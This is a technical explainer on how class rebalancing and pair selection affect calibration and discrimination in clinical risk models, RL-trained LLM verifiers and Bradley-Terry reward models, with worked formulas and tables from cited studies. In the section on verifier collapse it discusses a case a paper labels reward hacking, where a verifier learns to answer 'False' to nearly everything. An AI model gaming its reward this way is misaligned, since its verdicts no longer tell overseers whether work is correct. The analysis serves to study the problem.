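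van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumor in or near an ovary, 20% of whom had a malignancy. They fitted logistic regressions with three predictors to 2,695 of the women and tested them on the other 674. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 whether they rebalanced the training data or not.

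Rebalancing made calibration much worse. The researchers measured calibration by the calibration intercept, the constant one would have to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average. The intercept was about 0.05 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, so the rebalanced models greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. Raising the share of malignancies in the training set from 19.2% to 50% should add log(0.808/0.192) = 1.44 to the log-odds, so the theory accounts for nearly all of the error.

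It doesn't quite account for everything. A calibration slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme. For standard logistic regression, the slope was 0.99 on the original data and 0.85 after undersampling. Undersampling left only 1,036 of the 2,695 training patients, and a model fitted to fewer patients overfits more.

The same study shows that rebalancing can seem to help because models are compared at a fixed cut-off of 0.5. At that cut-off, the standard model trained on the original data caught 31% of malignancies with a specificity of 96%. The rebalanced models caught 69% to 75% with specificities of 74% to 78%, a large improvement in both sensitivity and Youden's J. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 0.192, the share of malignancies in training, gave results in the same range without rebalancing.

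The researchers also ran 2,000 simulations in each of 24 scenarios, varying the sample size, the number of predictors and the frequency of the outcome. In the scenarios where 1% of patients had the outcome, rebalancing never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. This is unsurprising, since a sample of 2,500 contains about 25 patients with the outcome, and undersampling would cut the sample to about 50 patients.

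The theory is most likely to hold for logistic regression on simulated logistic data. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms, including random forests and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees). They drew the two classes from normal distributions with different spreads, so the true log-odds were curved and a plain logistic regression could not fit them exactly. Across 18 scenarios with 2,000 datasets each, models trained without an imbalance correction were always calibrated at least as well as models trained with one.

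Carriero and colleagues then tried to repair the scores by adding the best single constant to the log-odds. This did not always work, so with flexible algorithms rebalancing must sometimes distort the scores by more than a constant shift in the log-odds.

### Ten real datasets

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) studied this question in *Tipping the Balance* using ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcome rates from 1.9% to 34.9%. They trained models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks on the original data and on three versions rebalanced to 1:1, then tested all of them on data with the original outcome rate.

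On average, rebalancing worsened the Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, without improving AUC. The typical change in AUC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling (not statistically distinguishable from zero) and −0.01 for SMOTE. The Brier score worsened by 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method.

Their individual results can also be used to test the intercept theory. The table below compares the calibration intercepts of six models with the value expected after rebalancing to 1:1, −log((1 − π)/π), where π is the outcome's frequency. All six intercepts were fairly close to zero before rebalancing.

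| Outcome and model | Frequency | Expected | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Elevated ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.38 | −1.32 | −1.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
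| Elevated ketones, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

TabPFN is a pretrained neural network for tables of data. For logistic regression, the results of all three methods match the theory very closely. For the flexible models in the last two rows, undersampling still matches it, but oversampling and SMOTE don't, probably because a flexible model can fit the duplicated or artificial cases closely without raising its scores for new patients by the full amount. Even undersampling doesn't always match the theory. An XGBoost model for weekly hypoglycemia ended up at −1.02, while the formula gives −2.24.

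Anyone who plans to correct a grader's scores after training has a reason to prefer random undersampling to duplication. Undersampling discards data, but the error it causes is usually close to a known constant.

In one case, undersampling noticeably raised the AUC, from 0.88 to 0.91, for a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care from 3.7 million measurements. The area under its precision-recall curve, which gives more weight to the share of flagged cases that are correct, fell from 0.22 to 0.19, and its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling made the common class less dominant and so changed how the trees split the data. This looks like the invented example with the two checks, where AUC also improved while precision fell.

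Rebalancing damaged ranking most when outcomes were rare and datasets were small. Of 5,636 people with prediabetes, about 3% died of cardiovascular disease. A logistic regression had an AUC of 0.73 when trained on either the original or oversampled data, but 0.65 after undersampling and 0.62 after SMOTE. The researchers caution that their results may not extend to extremely small and highly imbalanced datasets. They also tested only 1:1 class ratios, and a milder correction might do less harm.

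### Why verifiers trained by reinforcement learning collapse

None of this explains what people have seen when training verifiers with reinforcement learning. In *Critique to Verify*, balancing the training data stopped the verifier from answering "False" to nearly everything. That looks like a large gain in discrimination, since a verifier that always gives the same answer has a J of zero.

The difference lies in what the training rewards. The clinical models output probabilities and, in the case of logistic regression, trained on a loss that is lowest when each probability is right. The verifier in *Critique to Verify* writes a critique that ends in a verdict, and its reward is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. When a share π of the solutions is correct, the average reward is

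π·TPR + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR)

With π at 25%, as in the unbalanced data, this equals 0.75 + 0.25·TPR − 0.75·FPR. Passing more solutions raises the reward only if the TPR rises more than three times as much as the FPR. The example judge from the previous section, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, would get an average reward of 0.75, the same as a verifier that always answered "False". A verifier can therefore discriminate reasonably well and get no extra reward for it.

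With a 1:1 mix, the average reward is (1 + J)/2. A constant answer now averages 0.5 and the example judge averages 0.8, so telling the two classes apart increases the reward.

Once the verifier has collapsed, it does not recover easily. *Critique to Verify* used a version of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the rewards of others sampled for the same prompt, in this case 16 critiques of the same solution. If all 16 give the same verdict, they earn the same reward, and the comparison produces no learning signal. The paper also removed the penalty that normally keeps the verifier close to its starting point.

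*Critique to Verify* calls the collapse reward hacking, but answering "False" to everything is close to the best policy for a weak verifier on that data. Instead of resampling, one could keep the original mix and triple the reward for verdicts on correct solutions, which changes the average reward in the same way.

Other verifiers are trained on balanced data for related reasons. Zheng and colleagues used equal numbers of positive and negative examples in the reinforcement learning stage of SCI-Verifier because they worried that the model would otherwise rely on label priors instead of reasoning. A verifier should rely on the prior when the evidence is weak and the prior is right. But if the deployed base rate is unknown, or the verifier will grade many policies, a 1:1 mix helps because the verdict then depends only on whether the evidence favors "correct" or "incorrect".

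Zheng and colleagues' benchmark is also balanced, so it can't show how much the verifier's training mix hurts accuracy on data with a different balance. A better test is the hard version of VerifyBench, where 29% of responses are correct. The larger SCI-Verifier was 90.3% accurate on it, almost the same as GPT-5 at 90.4%. When a verifier separates correct from incorrect responses that well, the prior doesn't change many verdicts.

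*CoVerRL* reports the most severe collapse, which occurred in a baseline that did not balance the verification data. The generator and verifier learn without any true labels, treating the most common answer to each problem as correct. In the baseline, the verifier came to accept almost no correct answers and reject nearly all incorrect ones. The system's final accuracy, measured after the model could revise the answers it had rejected, fell from around 45% to nearly zero.

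The paper's explanation is that solutions reaching the most common answer tend to resemble one another, whereas wrong answers come in many forms, so without balance the model overfits to the features of wrong ones. The paper also argues that balancing is equivalent to an implicit form of preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between a better and a worse response. The average reward for a pair of one correct and one incorrect solution suggests why: it is 1 plus the chance of accepting the correct one minus the chance of accepting the incorrect one, so raising or lowering both chances by the same amount leaves it unchanged.

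But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balance, because the baseline also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO. The much simpler comparison in *Critique to Verify* is better evidence that balance matters, though it is a single case.

Having equal numbers of positive and negative examples also doesn't guarantee that the examples are representative. *CoVerRL* takes its negative examples from the least common answer to each problem, but uses the verifier to catch problems where the most common answer is wrong. In a run with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share of incorrect samples that the verifier filtered out rose from about 22% to nearly 50% during training.

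### Rewarding verdicts makes scores overconfident

Reinforcement learning on verdicts also creates a calibration problem that balancing doesn't solve. Suppose a solution has a probability p of being correct, given everything the verifier can tell about it, and the verifier answers "True" with probability q. Its average reward is

q·p + (1 − q)·(1 − p)

This is linear in q, so the best q is 1 when p is above 0.5 and 0 when p is below 0.5. Cross-entropy, by contrast, is lowest when q equals p.

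*Critique to Verify* scores a solution by the share of 16 critiques that end in "True". A verifier that had fully optimized its reward would therefore give a score of 1 to solutions with a 60% and a 99% chance of being correct. If the verifier learned from a 1:1 mix of correct and incorrect solutions, but only 10% are correct in deployment, the true chances are 14% and 92%, and no correction based on the score alone can distinguish the two solutions.

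GRPO's usual normalization may speed this up. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the verdicts agree. If 15 of 16 verdicts are right, the one wrong verdict gets a weight of −3.9 instead of −0.94, so training pushes hard toward unanimity. *CoVerRL* uses this normalization, while *Critique to Verify* removes it. How close a real verifier gets to the extreme depends on how long it trains and how much randomness remains in its critiques, so one would have to measure its calibration directly.

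For such verifiers, the training mix determines which solutions fall on each side of the cut-off, rather than only shifting the scores by a constant. Full optimization would also erase the information needed to move the cut-off later. The choice of mix therefore matters more than it does for a grader that outputs probabilities.

### Gains that could be a moved cut-off

Rebalancing can also appear to help when an evaluation measures only verdicts. In *TIM-PRM*, Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a process reward model on solutions to math problems with images. Most steps in their training data were correct, and they worried that the model would learn to approve everything, so they multiplied the loss on solutions containing an incorrect step by a factor w. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, rose from 56.7 at w = 1 to 58.4 at 2, 59.1 at 4, 60.0 at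 8 and 60.3 at 10.

Kuang and colleagues conclude that the extra weight counteracts "lazy agreement" and sharpens the model's critical ability. That may be right, but moving the cut-off could produce a gain similar to their 3.6 points with no change in discrimination. Verifiers A and B from the table of 100 responses rank those responses identically, yet at a cut-off of 0.5, A has a macro F1 of 72.5 and B has 76.0, a difference of 3.5 points.

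The results on individual benchmarks are also noisy. On MMMU, for example, macro F1 was 59.1 at w = 4 and 53.1 at w = 8. The overall figure rises steadily, so the whole effect is unlikely to be chance, but the rise could come from a grader that is better at telling good responses from bad ones or from one that is just stricter.

Varying the cut-off would help to separate the two explanations. *Critique to Verify* did this for a different comparison, between its verifier before and after reinforcement learning. The researchers let the system decline to answer when the verifier's score was too low, then plotted accuracy against an "honesty score" that penalizes wrong answers more than abstentions. At the same accuracy, the honesty score was higher after reinforcement learning, which is harder to attribute to a change of cut-off than a single pair of numbers would be.

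### SWE-RM's ratio experiment

The most informative experiment on a language-model grader is in *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025). Its reward model reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software issue and predicts "YES" or "NO" for whether the attempt succeeded. The score is the probability of "YES" divided by the combined probability of "YES" and "NO". The model is trained with the ordinary next-token loss, so if training goes well, the scores should be calibrated for the mix of successes and failures in the training data.

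Shum and colleagues kept the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to unsuccessful attempts from 2:1 to 1:8. They then graded 32 attempts at each of 500 issues from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for two coding models. Qwen3-Coder-Flash resolves 51.6% of the issues with a single attempt and Qwen3-Coder-Max resolves 67.0%.

The table below adds two calculated columns to their results. The gap is the difference between the share of successes in training and the coding model's resolve rate. The expected ECE is the ECE that label shift alone would produce. As in the previous section, it equals the gap multiplied by 1 − D, where D is the difference in average score between correct and incorrect responses. Shum and colleagues don't report D, so the expected ECE uses an estimate based on the AUC, which assumes that the log-odds in each class follow a normal distribution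 with the same spread.

| Coding model | Training ratio | AUC | Issues resolved, best of 32 | Gap | Expected ECE | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash | 2:1 | 0.805 | 62.0% | 0.151 | 0.11 | 0.080 |
| Flash | 1:1 | 0.782 | 60.8% | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.132 |
| Flash | 1:2 | 0.789 | 61.0% | 0.183 | 0.14 | 0.235 |
| Flash | 1:4 | 0.789 | 61.6% | 0.316 | 0.25 | 0.185 |
| Flash | 1:8 | 0.778 | 60.2% | 0.405 | 0.35 | 0.349 |
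| Max | 2:1 | 0.755 | 71.0% | 0.003 | 0.00 | 0.121 |
| Max | 1:1 | 0.734 | 70.2% | 0.170 | 0.14 | 0.157 |
| Max | 1:2 | 0.736 | 69.4% | 0.337 | 0.28 | 0.371 |
| Max | 1:4 | 0.742 | 71.8% | 0.470 | 0.41 | 0.299 |
| Max | 1:8 | 0.738 | 70.6% | 0.559 | 0.51 | 0.541 |

These results show no trade-off between calibration and discrimination. The 2:1 grader has both the highest AUC and the lowest ECE for each coding model. The training ratio also affects AUC much less than ECE. Between the best and worst ratios, AUC differs by only 0.027 for Flash and 0.021 for Max, while ECE more than quadruples.

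The number of issues resolved by picking the top-scoring attempt out of 32 varies just as little. The range is 9 issues out of 500 (1.8 percentage points) for Flash and 12 (2.4 points) for Max. The best result for Max came from the 1:4 grader, whose ECE was 0.299.

The 1:8 grader didn't collapse, even though only 11% of its training examples were successes, compared with 25% for the verifier that collapsed in *Critique to Verify*. Its AUC for Flash was 0.778. The tasks and models differ, but we would expect this result if the verifier's collapse came from rewarding verdicts and not from the imbalance alone.

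Label shift explains the broad pattern in calibration. The two 1:8 graders have the largest gaps and the largest errors. Their reported ECEs are within about 0.03 of the expected values, and the 1:1 result for Max is also close.

Label shift alone doesn't explain several other results. If a grader was calibrated in training, label shift can't raise its ECE above the gap, yet four of the ten values exceed it. The clearest cases are 1:1 for Flash and 2:1 for Max, where there is almost no gap but the ECE is 0.132 and 0.121, so something other than the base rate is causing an error of more than 0.1.

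The ECE also doesn't rise steadily as successes become rarer. It drops from 1:2 to 1:4 for both coding models. On both, the 1:2 grader is worse than expected and the 1:4 grader is better, which suggests that the deviations come from the graders rather than from either coding model. Each ratio has only one set of results, so it's impossible to tell how much another training run would change them.

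Several differences could explain the remaining error. The training attempts came partly from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, and from other collections of software issues. The researchers also dropped issues on which no attempt succeeded. Each of these can change what successful and unsuccessful attempts look like, which would violate the label shift assumption.

Later experiments in the same paper indicate roughly how large such effects are. At the default 2:1 ratio, changing which models and collections supplied the training data moved the ECE between 0.033 and 0.148 for Flash and between 0.033 and 0.145 for Max. The amount of data had a larger effect, since a grader trained on 500 examples had an ECE of 0.481, about seven times that of one trained on 100,000. The difference between 2:1 and 1:1 for Flash (0.080 against 0.132) is well within the range that a change of data source can produce,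 but the jump to 0.349 at 1:8 is outside it.

In the same experiments, the AUC ranged from 0.776 to 0.814 for Flash and from 0.727 to 0.774 for Max. Changing the training ratio moved it less in both cases, so a developer who wants better discrimination would probably gain more from finding better data than from adjusting the ratio.

Shum and colleagues also compare two early graders, one trained at 2:1 and the other at 1:4, whose AUCs differ by 0.095. This gap can't be attributed to the ratio alone, because the 1:4 grader was also trained on data from a single collection of issues and a different mix of coding models. In the ratio experiment, moving from 2:1 to 1:4 lowered AUC by only 0.016 for Flash and 0.013 for Max.

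Shum and colleagues adopted a 2:1 ratio of successful to unsuccessful attempts as their default, partly because it uses all of their scarce successes and needs fewer failures. They didn't have enough successes to test higher ratios. The 2:1 ratio is sensible for coding models that resolve between half and two thirds of issues, but not as a general rule. If the same grader scored a model that resolved 10% of issues, the gap between the training success rate and the model's would be 0.57, and label shift alone would produce an ECE of about 0.42.

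## Do reward models trained on comparisons have a base rate?

A reward model trained on comparisons has no base rate of the kind a verifier has. Its training data records which of two responses is better, which doesn't determine how many responses are good. Prior mismatch appears only when someone converts the scores into probabilities of correctness or compares them across prompts. The choice of training pairs causes a different error, which usually stretches or shrinks the differences between scores instead of shifting all the scores by a constant.

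### The Bradley–Terry model

The standard reward model for human preferences gives each response x a single score r(x). The probability that response A beats response B is then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the Bradley-Terry model in 1952. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes their original version, in which each item has a positive strength w and A beats B with probability w_A/(w_A + w_B). The score r is the natural logarithm of w. If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%.

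To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of responses to the same prompt and have people or an automated checker pick the better one. The loss for a pair is the negative log of the model's probability that the picked response is better. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The label for a comparison depends on which response comes first, whereas ordinary logistic regression has a positive and a negative class. If response A is better, the label is 1 when the data lists A first and 0 when it lists B first. Listing every pair in both orders therefore makes exactly half the labels 1. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that, in that case, TPR and specificity both equal the share of pairs in which the better response has the higher score. If every pair consists of one correct and one incorrect response, drawn at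 random, that share is also the AUC within prompts.

The order of the responses in each pair still matters when measuring calibration. The dataset in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) always lists the winner second, so the paper's reliability diagrams cover only half of the probability range. Suppose a calibrated model gives the likely winner of every pair an 80% chance. If the winner is always listed second, the model gives the second response a chance of 0.8 in 80% of pairs and 0.2 in the rest, but that response wins every time. A naive calculation then gives an ECE of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, even though the model has no calibration error. *RewardUQ* avoids this by counting each pair in both orders.

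The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the loss. Each training pair compares responses to the same prompt, so the added constant can be different for each prompt.

### A likelihood ratio without a prior

Suppose a team samples two responses to a math problem, checks both, and keeps the pair if exactly one is correct. Let π be the policy's base rate on that problem. For responses a and b, there are two ways this can happen:

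- a is correct and b is incorrect, with probability π·p(a|correct) × (1 − π)·p(b|incorrect)
- a is incorrect and b is correct, with probability (1 − π)·p(a|incorrect) × π·p(b|correct)

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that a is the correct one. The factor π(1 − π) appears in both and cancels, which leaves

[p(a|correct) / p(a|incorrect)] ÷ [p(b|correct) / p(b|incorrect)]

The Bradley–Terry model sets the logarithm of these odds equal to r(a) − r(b). With enough data and a flexible enough network, the score is therefore

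r(x) = log [p(x|correct) / p(x|incorrect)] + c

where c is an unknown constant for the prompt. This is the same likelihood ratio that appeared in the formula for correcting a verifier's odds, but without the prior odds.

The base rate affects how many usable pairs a problem supplies. If the policy solves a problem with probability π, a random pair is usable with probability 2π(1 − π), which is 50% when π is 50%, 18% when π is 10% and 2% when π is 1%. Very hard and very easy problems therefore contribute few pairs, and the reward model may learn them badly, but the base rate does not bias the pairs they do contribute.

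The table below applies this to the 100 responses from the first section, treating them all as responses to one problem.

| Responses | Likelihood ratio | Score, if c = 0 | Probability at a 50% base rate | Probability at a 20% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 2.67 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.44 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.10 | −2.28 | 0.09 | 0.025 |

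The last two columns are the scores of verifiers B and A. A Bradley–Terry model trained on pairs of these responses captures what the two verifiers have in common. Supplying a base rate turns it into verifier A or verifier B, depending on the rate.

### Turning a score into a probability

Converting a score into a probability of correctness requires subtracting c and adding the log-odds of the base rate. Unlabeled scores aren't enough for this, because for any base rate, some constant makes the average probability equal to it. If the raw scores in the table were all 3 points higher, someone could work out that 4.39 has to be subtracted from every score only by knowing that the policy solves this problem 20% of the time.

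Applying a sigmoid to the raw score without this step amounts to assuming a base rate of 1/(1 + e^−c), which is 95% if c happens to be 3.

Some training methods fix the constant as a side effect. *RewardUQ* trains one of its designs, an ensemble of scoring heads, with a penalty on the square of r(winner) + r(loser) to keep the heads' scores from drifting apart. The usual loss doesn't depend on the constant, so even a small penalty can determine it. Centering the scores of the responses in the table would set c to −0.05, which implies a base rate of 49%. A sigmoid of the centered scores would give nearly the same values as verifier B, which is overconfident for a policy with a base rate of 20%.

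*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends adding a calibration layer for uses like safety gating, where a single score has to work as a probability. This is sensible, but the layer learns the base rate of the labeled responses it is trained on. If half of them are correct, the layer gives the grader the same prior mismatch as a verifier trained on a 1:1 mix.

Even if c were zero for every prompt, scores would not be comparable across prompts, for the same reason that a verifier's aren't when base rates differ. A score of 1 corresponds to a 23% chance of being correct on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, and a 96% chance on one that it solves 90% of the time. (If the scores are used only to compare responses to the same prompt, as in best-of-n or GRPO, the constant cancels.)

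*InfAlign* (2024) shows how much scores can vary between prompts. The researchers took a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness preferences, scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts, and plotted each score against the response's rank among the 100. The relationship between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt. The paper calls this miscalibration, but it defines calibration by rank rather than correctness, so even a policy that was always right would have a worst-ranked response.

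Raw scores can still be useful across prompts, because a network uses the same parameters for every prompt and can learn, for example, that insults lower the score everywhere. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that chatbot messages labeled harmful scored significantly lower than the rest, although the messages came from different conversations. A reasonable rule from *ResponseRank* (2025) is that comparisons are meaningful only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If annotators compared poems only with poems and proofs only with proofs, the data don't determine whether a good poem should outscore a good proof.

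### What happens to ties

The derivation above assumed that the team dropped every pair in which both responses were correct or both were incorrect. Suppose that annotators have to choose anyway, and that they flip a coin on such pairs. The chance that they prefer a to b becomes

½ + ½ · (s_a − s_b)

where s_a and s_b are the probabilities that a and b are correct, and these do depend on the base rate. Take one response from the top row of the table and one from the bottom row. If the data contains only pairs with one correct response, the top-row response wins 99% of the time. With coin flips, it wins 92% of the time at a base rate of 50%, 89% at 20% and only 57% at 1%, where both responses are probably wrong.

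A reward model trained without ties will therefore look overconfident on data where people had to choose, especially when the policy is nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Annotators usually aren't offered a tie, and *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) argues that if some of their true judgments are ties, a model trained on the forced choices misstates how strongly people prefer one response to another.

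Real preferences come in degrees, so the effect of dropping ties depends on when annotators declare them. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses two older models of how ties arise. In Davidson's model, the tie rate doesn't affect the odds of winning versus losing, so dropping ties leaves the scores unchanged. In Rao and Kupper's model, A wins with probability 1/(1 + e^−(d − α)), where d is A's lead in score and α ≥ 0 sets how common ties are. Dropping ties then multiplies small leads by 1 + t, where t is the tie rate for two equally good responses. If annotators call half of such pairs ties, a small lead becomes 1.5 times as large. Testing which model is more accurate requires data that still includes the ties.

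Evaluations drop ties too. *DualEval* (2026) tested two reward models on pairs with a clear human winner. The public model picked the winner in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the domain, and the proprietary one in 72% to 88%. Because the test left out ties, it didn't measure whether either model gives similar scores to responses that people consider equally good.

### Disputed pairs and wide gaps

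Dropping disputed pairs has a larger effect. Suppose each annotator independently has a 70% chance of preferring A to B. If a team asks five annotators and keeps only unanimous pairs, 17% of such pairs survive, and A wins 98.6% of those. In general, keeping only pairs on which all m annotators agree raises the odds to the power m, which multiplies the log-odds by m. Keeping every pair but recording only the majority vote has a milder effect, with A winning 84% of the time.

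This is the comparison version of rebalancing, since both change the data by selecting on the label. Rebalancing a verifier's data adds a constant to the log-odds, while requiring unanimity multiplies them. The remedy differs as well. Temperature scaling can't fix a verifier's prior mismatch, but it suits comparisons, where the prediction for two equally good responses should stay at 0.5. In this example, dividing all the score differences by five would undo the error completely. (With real data the right divisor would have to come from a sample of pairs that nobody filtered.)

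In simulations, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) found that reward models did worse as label noise increased, and the paper suggests that filtering out ambiguous pairs may be necessary. But the experiment corrupted the labels on purpose, so it doesn't show that a pair on which people genuinely split 60:40 does harm. Such pairs are some of the most useful data for calibration.

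Selecting pairs by their text instead of their label is less damaging in theory. A team might pair responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one, so that nearly every comparison is easy. The chance that one response beats another stays the same, so the Bradley–Terry model would still learn the right scores from unlimited data. In practice, it would learn small differences poorly. Suppose a and b are equally good and each beats c 99.3% of the time. With 1,000 comparisons of each against c, the estimated difference between a and b has a standard error of about 0.54. An error of that size would make the model predict 63:37 for a pair that is really 50:50. Comparing a with b directly 1,000 times would give a standard error of about 0.06.

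Near-ties become more common as a policy improves. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and that accuracy fell further as they raised the threshold. They suggest that good responses may be harder to tell apart, that the training data contained few of them, and that two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores. A drop in accuracy for the last reason doesn't indicate miscalibration, since a calibrated model's accuracy should be close to 50% when the two scores are close.

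### Position bias

Position bias is a tendency to prefer the response shown first, or the one shown second. Suppose it adds a constant b to the log-odds that the first response is preferred. A Bradley–Terry model scores each response separately, so it can't represent b. If the order is random, the bias acts as noise and shrinks the differences between scores. With b = 1, for example, a true lead of 2 looks like 1.67. If the order isn't random, the bias distorts the scores. A team that always shows its newest policy's response first would train a reward model that overrates that policy.

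An LLM judge that reads both responses in one prompt can have a base rate because its output can depend on their order. If the first response wins 70% of the pairs in its training data, the judge can learn to add 0.85 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. If the first response wins half the time in deployment, this is ordinary prior mismatch. If the training data always lists the winner second, the judge could get every training label right by always choosing the second response. Randomizing the order of the responses within each training pair prevents both problems.

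### Letting annotators reject both responses

Comparisons can measure absolute quality only if they include a fixed reference point. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose letting annotators reject every response. They give this "outside option" a score of zero, which removes the unknown constant. A response's score is then the log-odds that an annotator would choose it over rejecting everything, and a positive score means the response is acceptable for that prompt.

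The base rate returns along with the anchor. Rho and Lee note that class imbalance isn't a concern in ordinary comparisons, since the position of a response carries no meaning, but that the share of rejections can be very different from the share of any response. If the true share of choices for option i is Q(i) and a team resamples its data to make it H(i), the score of response i shifts by

log [H(i)/Q(i)] − log [H(0)/Q(0)]

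where option 0 is rejection. Suppose annotators see two responses and reject both 60% of the time, choosing each one 20% of the time. Resampling to equal thirds adds log 3, or 1.10, to every score. A response that should have a score of −0.7 gets 0.4 and counts as acceptable.

Rho and Lee conclude that developers must not rebalance such data. That seems too strict, because a team that knows Q and H can subtract the shift afterwards, as it could for a verifier. Their other argument, that the rejection rate is useful information about how good the policy is, is more persuasive. Developers have sometimes discarded this information. For example, Rho and Lee report that preprocessing removed the examples labeled "Neither response is valid" from the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset.

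An anchor based on people's standards can also move. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzes 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two anonymous models and can vote that both are bad. It includes only pairs of models whose versions never changed. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, compared with an average share of 17.1% over the whole period. In 2024, the rise was 1.91 points a month, while the stronger model's share of the decisive votes had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

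For the 14 pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. In Rho and Lee's model, that would lower every response's score by roughly 0.5. Chen and colleagues found the same drift within individual voters, and controlling for the language, content and difficulty of prompts didn't remove it. This suggests concept shift rather than label shift, since the same response is now less likely to count as acceptable. A reward model with an outside option therefore needs fresh labels periodically, while one trained on decisive comparisons avoids most of this drift but can't identify an acceptable response.

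### What calibration studies have measured

Most studies of reward model calibration test pairs of responses, by checking whether a response with a predicted 80% chance of winning wins 80% of the time. Bai and colleagues did this in 2022 for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They plotted accuracy against the difference in score and compared it with the Bradley–Terry curve. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The test data came from the same distribution as the training data. They warn that the scores became less reliable as reinforcement learning pushed them higher.

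Two papers from 2024 that use the term "calibration" correct biases in what reward models favor, but neither correction turns a score into a probability of correctness. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng et al.) found that reward models favor responses that express high confidence, regardless of quality. It changed reward model training in one method and the reward calculation in another, which made the policy's stated confidence more accurate. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang et al.) used local regressions to estimate how reward varies with length, in order to remove length bias. *CHARM* (2025) similarly corrects a bias toward particular policies. It uses Chatbot Arena scores to adjust reward models that overrate those policies' responses, so that the win rates they imply between policies come closer to human ones.

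*RewardUQ* tests more recent reward models on pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. The researchers trained several types of reward model on about 62,000 comparisons, starting from Qwen3 models and Skywork reward models. They examine calibration in detail for two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, and the ECE was below 0.1 for every type. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 50%, and it was slightly overconfident when its predictions were further from 50%. These results are encouraging, though the researchers had chosen their training settings partly by requiring an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data.

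*WildReward* (2026) also reports good calibration on pairs, for a reward model trained on people's reactions in real conversations. Before measuring calibration, the researchers fitted a slope and an intercept to the score differences on half of the benchmark. The slope can undo the stretching that pair selection causes, so the result shows that the score differences are informative but doesn't show that their original scale was right.

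When people disagree about which response is better, a calibrated prediction should match the share who prefer each one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* by Halpern and colleagues (2025) trains a small ensemble of reward models so that the share of models preferring a response matches the share of annotators who prefer it. This only works if the disputed pairs are still in the data.

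Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley–Terry models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. They converted the four scores into probabilities that add up to 1, so the prompt constant cancels and the test is still relative. The base rate is 25% by construction, whereas four fresh samples from a policy could all be wrong. They also excluded the benchmark's "Ties" category, where several responses can be correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, but the link was weakest for math and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that small errors in these areas can make a response completely wrong, so confidence tracks correctness less well.

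*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has the clearest test of absolute quality. Its reward model outputs probabilities for levels of quality instead of a single Bradley–Terry score. The researchers grouped the levels into bad, normal and good, and compared the model's predictions on RewardBench with labels that GPT-4o and people had verified. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 26.7% for the original Qwen-2.5-32B model, 10.6% after training and 5.2% for a second trained version, and accuracy was 70%, 81% and 91% respectively. These ECEs apply to RewardBench's mix of good and bad responses, and the error could be much larger on responses from a policy that produces a different mix.

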